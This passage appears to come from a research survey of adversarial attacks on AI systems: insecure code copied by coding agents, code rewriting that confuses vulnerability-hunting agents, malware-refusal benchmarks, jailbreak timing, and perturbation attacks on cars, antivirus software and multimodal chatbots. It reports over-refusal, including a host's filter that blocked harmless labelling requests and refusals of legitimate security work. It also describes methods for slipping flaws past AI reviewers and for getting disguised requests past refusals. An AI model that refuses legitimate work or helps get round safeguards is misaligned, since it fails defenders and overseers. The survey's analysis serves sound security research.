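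The agents often knew enough to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. Telling them to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

These experiments were not evasion attacks, because the insecure code differed in substance from the secure code, whereas renaming a variable doesn't change what the code does. The study also explicitly excludes attackers who plant flaws on purpose. But an attacker could exploit the agents' tendency to imitate existing code by contributing one insecure function. The flaw would have to get past a reviewer once, and agents might then copy it into places the attacker never touched.

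The best evidence on how recent agents handle changes that preserve a program's behaviour concerns bug fixing, not security. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote projects by renaming variables, swapping the branches of conditions and adding code that never runs, then tested agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models on 54 bug reports. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and test set. When the researchers added too many decoys, the agents often noticed and restored the original files.

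Recent agents therefore seem to cope well with random rewrites. But Mahmud and colleagues note that their figures are a lower limit on the possible damage, since they did not search for the worst rewrite. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Payload* that the success rate of attacks hidden in a project can also vary 4.5-fold with the kind of task the user gives the agent.

### Defences for secure coding

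Several research groups have tried to make models write safer code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three of these defences in January 2026. SVEN adds a learned set of numbers to the start of the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure code. PromSec has a model write a program, checks it for flaws, repairs it and rewords the prompt, then repeats the process until the check finds no flaws.

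The team first used each defence's own measure of security. They either reversed security advice in the comments, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation", or rewrote the comments as informal questions from a beginner. Reversed advice lowered SVEN's security rate by about 13 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's by 8.4 points from 89.0%. The beginner's questions lowered SVEN's rate by about 9 points and SafeCoder's by about 3. The questions are arguably the fairer test of robustness, because a model that disables input validation when told to is following its instructions.

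PromSec's score rose from 88% to 95% with reversed advice. When the team ran the programs, they found that the score had risen because many programs were broken, and a program that crashes at once contains few flaws for a checker to find. In a second set of tasks, the automatic checker CodeQL approved 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60.0% of them did not work.

The table shows the share of programs that passed tests of both function and security.

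| Defence | Original comments | Reversed advice | Beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Tessa and colleagues emphasise a combined measure, on which the defences scored 7.0% to 15.5% without an attack and 3.4% to 17.6% under attack. A program supposedly had to pass these same tests and three other checks to count. Extra checks can't increase the number of programs that pass, yet all three scores without an attack are higher than those in the table, so the table is probably more reliable.

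The comparison includes no undefended models, so the low scores do not show that the defences made things worse. The underlying models were weak to begin with. One used with SVEN solved only 14.0% of a standard set of short programming problems without the defence, and 11.7% with it.

*SecureForge* (2026) reports that even without an attacker, more than 13% of programs from frontier models were vulnerable when the prompt asked for secure code and included guidelines. Automatically optimised instructions reduced the rate of flaws by up to 48% without making the programs less likely to work. The method targets mistakes on ordinary requests, so these results provide little evidence of how well the instructions would work against a planted comment.

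### Training on perturbed prompts

Developers can also train a model on prompts that contain errors, which is similar to, but simpler than, the adversarial training used for image classifiers. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues did this with small models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026). They added typing errors, substituted synonyms and rephrased sentences, then measured how often the resulting code worked. The last column gives the average relative loss, the share of a model's original successes that it loses when the prompts are perturbed.

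| Training | Success, clean prompts | Success, perturbed prompts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Further training on clean prompts | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Further training on perturbed prompts | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from further training, whether the training prompts were clean or perturbed. Perturbing them raised success on perturbed test prompts by half a point and lowered success on clean ones by one point. The relative loss overstates the benefit because it also shrinks when a model does worse on clean prompts. For DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model in the study, the relative loss was 15.2% after training on perturbed prompts and 12.2% after training on clean ones.

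Liu and colleagues used random perturbations and measured only whether the code worked. Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples made by their own attack, and the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time against each of these models.

### Rewriting code to confuse agents that look for flaws

Agents can also search existing software for vulnerabilities, which helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a program and miss the same flaw in the next. In one networking library, the developers had moved a few lines that copy and send data into a separate function. The program behaved as before, but the agent followed a false lead and never found the flaw.

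The team collected 21 common kinds of edit from the histories of real projects and had an agent apply them to programs with known flaws. They checked each time that the program still passed its tests and still contained the flaw. To succeed, the agent under test had to produce an input that crashed the flawed program but not the repaired one.

Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. The rate for the best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, and to 20.0% when the researchers combined three kinds of edit. In 80% of a sample of its failures, the agent submitted an input that did not trigger any flaw. It had usually not run out of money or time.

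Zhu and colleagues propose such rewriting as a defence for organisations that can't afford to scan their own software. It would slow attackers down while the organisations find and repair the flaws. When they tested it against an attacker who adapts, quadrupling the agent's budget still left its success rate about 20 points below its rate on the original code. They also told the agent which kind of edit they had used and let it rewrite the program before searching it. This recovered only 3.5 points, compared with 25.9 points for artificial changes such as giving variables confusing names.

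Part of the effect may come from how the team chose the programs. They kept only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code. If an agent's success varies between versions of a program, a version chosen because the agent succeeded on it will tend to look easier than the others. In a test on four tasks, edits in the opposite direction, such as moving a function's code back to where the function was used, also lowered the success rate. Selection can't explain the whole effect, because reformatting the code did not lower the rate. Some edits made flaws easier for other models to find, and one raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%.

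Another drawback of rewriting as a defence is that it leaves the flaw in the program. If the software is open source, an attacker can download an older version and search that instead. An attacker could also use rewriting to slip a flaw past an AI reviewer, by trying several natural-looking versions of the same code and submitting one in which the reviewer found nothing.

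## Tests of whether models refuse to write malware

A third way to obtain malicious code is to ask a language model to write it. Researchers measure how often models refuse such requests, and published refusal rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%. The studies differ in the models tested, the requests used and the way answers are scored.

### Refusal as a classification

A model that answers some requests and declines others sorts them into two classes. Developers can train the model itself to do this, using harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to decline similar requests. They can also run a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tries to measure the most a model could do in a cyberattack. In one such test, AISI had the model providers' cyber classifiers switched off, and it notes that the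 public does not get models in this form.

Both kinds of safeguard can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, just as a malware detector can miss malware or flag a harmless program. Rewording a harmful request until the model answers it therefore resembles an evasion attack.

The analogy with image classifiers fails when rewording changes what the user is asking for. A perturbed photograph of a panda still shows a panda, so any other answer is wrong. But a program that tries thousands of passwords on a login page could serve a thief or the administrator who is testing the page. If the user explains more about the purpose, the right response may change. The model can't check that explanation, and researchers have to decide which requests it should have refused.

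Because there is also no agreed distance between two requests, researchers can only report how a model did on a particular list.

### Thirteen lists of requests

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of requests for malicious code.

| Set | Year | Size | What the requests ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Harmful help of many kinds, including 129 requests for code |
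| CyberSecEval | 2023–24 | 1,000 in the first version | Help with ten kinds of activity in a cyberattack |
| RMCBench | 2024 | 473 | Malware, described in words or based on existing code |
| RedCode | 2024 | 4,210 | Risky actions by coding agents, and 160 pieces of harmful software |
| MCGTest | 2024 | 406 | Malware modelled on real examples |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | Misuse of many kinds, with about 10 requests for malware or hacking |
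| CySecBench | 2025 | 12,662 | Ten types of cyberattack, in requests written by language models |
| MalwareBench | 2025 | 3,520 | Malware, in 320 requests with 11 disguised versions of each |
| CIRCLE | 2025 | 1,260 | Code that uses up a computer's processor time, memory or disk |
| MOCHA | 2025 | About 10,000 | Malware, in single messages or longer conversations |
| ASTRA | 2025 | 1,995 | Harmful software, with a note explaining the harm in each request |
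| Scam2Prompt | 2025 | 1,559 | Ordinary programs, in requests that had led models to include scam web addresses |
| JAWS-Bench | 2025 | 464 | Malware from coding agents, with or without existing code to build on |

A refusal means different things in different test sets. Models refused nearly all of AdvBench's requests when asked plainly, but three-quarters of those requests have nothing to do with code. On CIRCLE, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of requests and GPT-4.1 only 0.5%. CIRCLE's requests include programs that fill up memory, which are much less obviously malicious than ransomware and which many programmers write by accident.

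On Scam2Prompt, a model should usually write the requested program without the scam address rather than refuse, because the person asking appears to be an ordinary developer. The models produced malicious code for 12.7% to 43.8% of these requests, which is a serious failure to keep scam addresses out of the code rather than a failure to refuse.

### How researchers score the answers

In tests of whether a language model refuses to write malware, someone has to decide whether each response counts as a refusal. A response may contain a warning followed by the program, or a program that doesn't work. Image classifiers are easier to score because their labels can be compared with the correct ones.

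Some of the thirteen sets used a language model or another automatic classifier to judge the models' output. Scam2Prompt checked the generated code against services that list known scam addresses. RedCode ran agents' actions in an isolated environment and assessed the harmful software the agents wrote with VirusTotal, whose antivirus products can miss new malware.

JAWS-Bench scores several stages separately. Coding agents that started with an empty project accepted 61% of the malicious requests, but only 27% of the requests led to an attack that ran from start to finish. Either number could reasonably serve as the failure rate.

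Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen teams reported how well independent raters agreed on the refusal labels. The MalwareBench team came closest by comparing GPT-4o's verdicts on 300 answers with those of human experts. The two agreed about 80% of the time on a four-level scale of how harmful the answer was, and about 90% when the team merged the scale into two levels.

An error rate of 10% matters most for the safest models. Suppose a judge mislabels one in ten refusals and one in ten other answers. A model that refuses 99% of requests would score about 89%, and nearly all of its apparent failures would be refusals that the judge mislabeled.

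### Why the rates are not comparable

RMCBench was the first benchmark designed specifically to measure resistance to requests for malicious code. In its 2024 results, eleven models, including GPT-4, refused 28.71% of requests overall. That figure depends heavily on the choice of requests, since the models refused 40.36% of those made in words alone but only 11.52% of those that gave them existing code to work on.

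These figures imply that about 60% of the requests were in words. The same models would have scored about 37% overall if that proportion had been 90%, and about 14% if it had been 10%. A reader who saw only those two totals might think they came from different groups of models, one more than twice as safe as the other.

Disguised requests have often succeeded where plain ones failed. In MalwareBench's tests of 29 models, the average refusal rate was 60.93% for plain requests and 39.92% for disguised ones. The same model will therefore have a lower refusal rate on a test set with many disguised requests than on one with few. The software around the model also matters. In JAWS-Bench's tests, attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked as an agent as when it only answered a message.

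All of these results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how often the models of late 2026 refuse. The thirteen sets are also public, so developers can train models on them, and a high refusal rate on a well-known set may partly reflect such training.

Measuring how long experts take to get past a safeguard avoids some of these problems, because the experts can adapt to each model. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a method that worked across many harmful requests had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces such methods even against the best-defended systems, so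 the need for hours of expert work may not remain much of an obstacle.

### Working code and knowledge

Most of the sets mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations. A model that explains how ransomware works but won't write it could get the same score as one that writes it but won't explain it. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, tried to separate the two kinds of request. They had five language models label each of 3,133 requests from four of the sets as "code" or "knowledge". The majority label was "code" for 1,618 requests and "knowledge" for 1,515, and all five models agreed on 69.3% of the requests.

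The share of requests that were for code varied widely between sets. Every request from RMCBench was for code, compared with a quarter of those from AdvBench. Young and Moody selected 1,820 requests from CySecBench because their wording suggested code, but 1,125 of them were for explanations or other text.

After further checks, they released 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge. They did not measure refusal rates in this paper, but in their review they mention an unpublished test of thirteen coding models. All thirteen refused requests for knowledge more often than requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The reverse would be preferable if working malware is more dangerous than an explanation of it.

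But the comparison may not be fair. All 388 knowledge requests come from AdvBench, which also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation, so a model might refuse many of them because of their subject rather than because they ask for text. Testing the effect of form alone would require pairs of requests about the same malware, one asking for the program and the other for an explanation.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) extended the collection to eight sets and 6,675 requests, and used a new panel of five models. The new panel gave the same label as the old one to 94.45% of the requests that both had seen. That agreement is impressive, even though the panels were not fully independent. GLM-5.1 replaced its predecessor, GLM-5, and Qwen3-Coder-Next is on both lists, although Young and Moody say the panels had no model in common.

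The larger collection has a more serious problem as a test of refusal. Of its 4,748 requests labelled as asking for malicious code, 971, about a fifth, come from Scam2Prompt. The labelling models decided only whether a request asked for code, not whether a model should refuse it. A model that behaved perfectly would answer these 971 requests with harmless programs, but a simple refusal rate would count each of those answers as a failure.

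### Refusals in real conversations

Researchers wrote or generated most of the requests in these sets, so the requests may differ from what people actually ask. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, including 82,843 in which ChatGPT wrote code. They searched for phrases typical of refusals and checked whether ChatGPT then wrote the code when the user followed up.

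| Wording of the refusal | Refusals | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot" or similar | 1,085 | 26 |
| An apology | 533 | 25 |
| Mentions illegality | 152 | 40 |
| Mentions security | 41 | 0 |
| Mentions malware | 34 | 7 |
| Mentions a policy violation | 14 | 14 |

Many of these refusals were unrelated to harm. The "cannot" group includes requests for programs that were too large, such as a complete banking system. The model later reversed 7 of the 34 refusals that mentioned malware, or about 21%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 10% and 37%.

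A reversal isn't necessarily an error, because the user may have explained a legitimate purpose or asked for something less harmful. The sample is also skewed because it includes only conversations that contain code, so it leaves out users who gave up after an immediate refusal.

It is unclear which models refused. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they found the refusals by sending old requests to newer models, but that experiment used only the first message of each conversation. The follow-up messages seem to come from the original chats. The table is therefore better evidence that users sometimes persuade a model to comply after it refuses than of how often this happens with any current model.

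### What refusal protects

A model that fails to refuse does little harm if it can't write working malware. RedCode found in 2024 that more capable models wrote more effective harmful software when they complied. By the end of 2026, the strongest models could do far more than write a program on request.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with a security company and did not plant a way in. The models' only instruction was to get administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and they received no login details.

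| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. Both successful models did original security research during the test and built or repaired their own tools. A user who could get them to cooperate would not need to know how to write malware or which malware to ask for.

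The network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's in several ways. Its computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. All the runs used the same small network, so they show that the models succeed there consistently but don't measure how many real networks the models could enter.

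AISI did not repeat the test with the safeguards on, so the results show which capabilities the safeguards have to restrict but not how well they restrict them. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that, according to OpenAI, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its cybersecurity functions.

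A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in OpenAI's safety policy if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to the second condition, although the target was a simulation. At that level, a safeguard that stops 99% of harmful requests may not be enough, because an attacker may need only one success.

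### Models that anyone can download

Refusal protects much less when a model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its learned parameters and anyone can run it on their own computers. Users can train the model further to weaken its refusals, and the developer can't monitor its use or force users to keep a separate filter.

In 2026 AISI compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that AISI found the open models' own safeguards largely ineffective. A long test on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

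If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between about March and June 2027. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI also thinks comparable abilities may reach open-weight models in 2027. But before the Astra models, AISI cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.

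By these estimates, even perfect refusals by closed models would only delay wider access to such abilities. A delay of several months is still valuable if defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in that time.

### The cost to defenders

Safeguards can also block defenders, whose requests can look just like an attacker's. A security researcher may need to write an attack to check that a fix works, or take malware apart to see what it does. Young and Moody argue that blocking explanations as well as malicious programs would harm teaching, research and defence.

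Most test sets contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This makes over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests, harder to study than compliance. A similar problem affects a study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who sent 1,126 old coding requests to five newer models. Cohere's models refused most often, and the researchers took this as a sign of stronger ethical alignment. But ChatGPT had originally answered all of these requests with code, and many were ordinary programming tasks, so some of the extra refusals may have been mistakes.

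The second version of CyberSecEval introduced the false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones.

Young and Moody documented one case by accident when they asked models to label the 6,675 requests in their larger collection. The service hosting one of the models blocked 123 requests every time, including 115 of the 520 from AdvBench (22%). The researchers wanted only a one-word label, which would not have helped anyone carry out the request. The harmful text apparently triggered the filter regardless of the task. The 22% comes from one provider's filter and an unusually alarming set of texts, so it does not estimate how often everyday security work would be blocked.

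Even a low false refusal rate can affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 40 of 100,000 coding requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would stop 38 malicious requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Making the filter strict enough to catch the last two would probably block many more legitimate requests.

Blocking requests also burdens companies' security teams more than it burdens criminals. A criminal whose request is blocked can switch to an open-weight model and ignore its licence and safeguards. A security team may have to follow company rules about which models it can use, and would lose access to the strongest ones.

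Verification of the kind OpenAI describes could reduce this problem, because it gives the provider information that the text of a request doesn't contain. The provider can then allow a known security team to do work that it blocks for an anonymous user. This depends on the provider checking identities well and on verified users keeping their accounts secure. It may also suit large companies better than independent researchers or the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

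## Tests on commercial products and physical objects

Most experiments on evasion attacks feed an altered file straight into a model that the researchers run themselves. In a product, the attacker may also have to get the perturbation past a camera, image processing or a second detector. Success rates in tests on cars, antivirus software and commercial chatbots have ranged from 7% to more than 90%.

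### Stickers on a stop sign

A perturbation computed for one photograph of a stop sign is of little use on a road, because a moving camera sees the sign from a new distance and angle in every frame. The attacker also can't alter the background, the camera may not register very faint changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the search for the perturbation. Their method minimises

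λ‖M·δ‖ + P + E[J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)].

The last term is the average loss for the target answer t, here "Speed Limit 45", over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. The team photographed signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and made more variations by computer. Tᵢ moves the perturbation with the sign, so if the sign is tilted in a picture, the perturbation is too. A pattern that works at 10 feet but fails at 30 gets a poor average, so the search favours patterns that work from most positions. The mask M confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign, P is a penalty for colours that are hard to print, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes.

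To choose the mask, the team first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with an L1 penalty that concentrated it in a few areas. They then placed sticker shapes over those areas and ran the search again. This produced a few black and white rectangles that could pass for graffiti.

The team had trained the classifier to recognise 17 kinds of US road sign. In the stationary test, it labelled the stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. It made the same error in 84.8% of the frames sampled from phone video taken from a car moving at up to 20 mph. Some errors were by small margins, such as at 5 feet and an angle of 15 degrees, where the classifier's confidence was 39% for "Speed Limit 45" and 30% for "Stop".

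The attackers had full access to the classifier, and they cropped every image by hand so that the sign was in the expected place. With roughly random cropping, the share labelled "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70%, although 90% were still mislabelled. A car has no one to crop its images, so it needs a detector, which locates and labels objects in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the stickers' relevance on these grounds. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method and fooled YOLO, a widely used detector.

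*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) noted that such attacks require someone to alter each sign, and that people can see the alterations. It proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead.

### Four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a version of the sticker method. They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, used as substitutes for the cars' own, and relied on the attacks transferring to the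 cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two it missed the sign every time, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one used the sticker method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. A product can therefore be easier to fool than a research model, even if most are harder.

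Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise the sign only once during its approach, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent recognition for the entire approach.

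Suppose the car's approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability p. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability pᵐ. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed in only one stretch, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to the sticker method with full access to the detector, the success rate fell from 56.8% for single frames to 6.6% for whole approaches.

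The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the stretches were independent. Views of a sign from 20 metres and 15 metres are similar, so an attack that works at one distance will often work at the other. The true gap between hiding and faking a sign is therefore probably smaller than the formula suggests. The team did not test fake signs on the cars.

Memory also can't fully explain the low success rate, because the car without it was never fooled and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Poor transfer could explain many of the failures, since nobody outside the companies knows how similar the cars' detectors are to the public ones.

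The driving conditions may have favoured the cars as well. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cameras had about six times as long to detect each sign as they would at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. But the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

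### An antivirus product

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed that it could get most malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that relied on a neural network. The company's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers took the software apart on their own computers and found that text inside a file strongly influenced its score, which ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the safest. Adding text from a particular harmless program to the end of a malicious file was often enough to make the file look safe. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999. The altered malware still ran, and no other part of the product stopped it.

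Biggio and colleagues had exploited much the same weakness in PDF detectors six years earlier. But here one block of text worked for most files, so the researchers did not need to compute a gradient or make a new perturbation for each one.

Skylight reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass". Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%. Even 50% would be serious, because an attacker with a copy of the product can check each file before using it and discard the ones that fail.

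Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing without warning Cylance first. The company released an automatic update three days after the publication. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the update had three parts:

- It added checks for attempts to manipulate the features that the model measures.
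- It changed the model to notice when a few features had too much influence on the score.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance called the problem "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, expected the update to stop the published text from working but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still exploit the remaining features. It advised customers to use other layers of detection too, such as scanning files at the email server. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber said the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the fix for businesses.

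### Perturbed images on commercial chatbots

Researchers now often attack commercial language models that accept images. The usual test pairs each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target picture. The attacker perturbs each photograph within an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the standard budget for CIFAR-10, to make the model describe the target instead. In a successful attack, the model might describe a photograph of a dog as a plate of food.

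The attacker can't see inside the commercial model, so they develop the perturbation on public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and it then has to transfer to the commercial model. Over about 300 small steps, the attacker alters the photograph to bring its numbers closer to those of the target picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) do this with five encoders at once, matching small regions as well as the whole picture. Their attack, IAU-FOA, also varies the brightness and colour balance during the search, for the same reason that Eykholt and colleagues varied the distance and angle.

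*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes another attack of this type, PRAF-Attack, which takes about 109 seconds per image on one data-centre chip. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against an older and a newer model from the same company.

| Attack | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | GPT-4o: 92.5% | GPT-5.4: 60.8% |
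| PRAF-Attack | Gemini 2.5: 81.3% | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | Claude 4.6: 69.2% | Claude 4.7: 76.5% |
| IAU-FOA | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% |
| IAU-FOA | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| IAU-FOA | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |

OpenAI's newer models resisted attacks better in both comparisons, while the results for Google's and Anthropic's models were mixed. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found that small GPT-5 models were more robust than small GPT-4.1 models on a test in which the model judges whether a picture and a text match. None of the companies has disclosed enough about its image processing to explain these differences.

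Better attacks have more than cancelled out the improvement in the models. Against GPT-5.4, a well-known attack from 2025 succeeded 21.9% of the time, one from early 2026 succeeded 39.0% of the time, and IAU-FOA succeeded 67.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to fool than GPT-5.5 with the same attack, but IAU-FOA fools it more often than the older attacks fooled GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, so their results don't cover the Astra models.

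A "success" in these tests is often only a partial match. The commercial model describes both the perturbed photograph and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 counts as a success. Attempts on Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.592 and succeeded 75.6% of the time, so the successes averaged at most about 0.78, even if every failure scored zero. Chance matches are rare, however, because the weakest attack in the same study succeeded only about 0.1% of the time.

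Letting the model reason before it answers makes little difference to the attack's success rate. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), reasoning changed the rate from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This fits McDonald and colleagues' suspicion that reasoning can't help much if the model has already misperceived the image.

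The choice of substitute models matters far more. In that study, using one encoder instead of three reduced the success rate to 6% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Claude Opus 4.6. The high success rates therefore depend on combining several good public encoders, which anyone can download.

### How the rest of the system affects an attack

A perturbation as small as 1/255 per pixel would disappear in print or in the noise of a camera sensor. Eykholt and colleagues therefore had to use visible stickers and make them look like ordinary vandalism.

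Image processing also weakens perturbations, but not enough to make these attacks rare. Jia and colleagues processed their perturbed images in several ways before sending them to six commercial models.

| Processing | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 3 × 3 block | 60.5% |
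| DISCO, a network that tries to remove perturbations | 58.7% |

These figures come from only 100 image pairs per model, and the sample seems to have been easy for the attacker, since the success rate without processing was 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs. The attacker also didn't adjust for the filters. An attacker who knew about the median filter could include it in the search, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defences, and the success rate would probably fall less. The study doesn't report how much the filters hurt the models' descriptions of ordinary photographs.

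Using several sensors or sources of information should make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool all of them or make the system trust the wrong one. A map that includes a stop sign could correct a camera that misses it. The tests on cars don't show whether maps help, because no map would have included temporary signs on a garage roof. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources. The brands' manuals and websites mention only cameras.

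Query limits constrain attacks on some products much more than on others. Each test on a car requires printing a sign and driving past it, and the drive took Wang and colleagues about three minutes. A label-only attack that needed 1,000 queries would take around 50 hours of driving, plus the time to make the signs. Query limits hardly matter for antivirus software that runs on a customer's computer, because the attacker can test files on a private copy as often as they like.

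Attacks on commercial chatbots may not need any queries. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover parts of a photograph to see how a model's description changes, then concentrate the perturbation on the parts that affect the description most. Their best success rate was 97% when they used the commercial model for this step, and 93% when they used a public model and never queried the commercial one. A provider that blocks suspicious series of queries would have little chance of noticing the second attack.

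### Whether anyone would choose these attacks

Researchers ran these tests and chose each attack because they wanted to study it. An attacker with a practical aim would compare the attack with other ways to achieve that aim.

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which works on every make of car and on human drivers. Stickers have the advantage of leaving the sign looking normal enough that nobody replaces it. They might appeal to an attacker who wants to affect only automated cars, but that attacker would have to know which cars the stickers fool.

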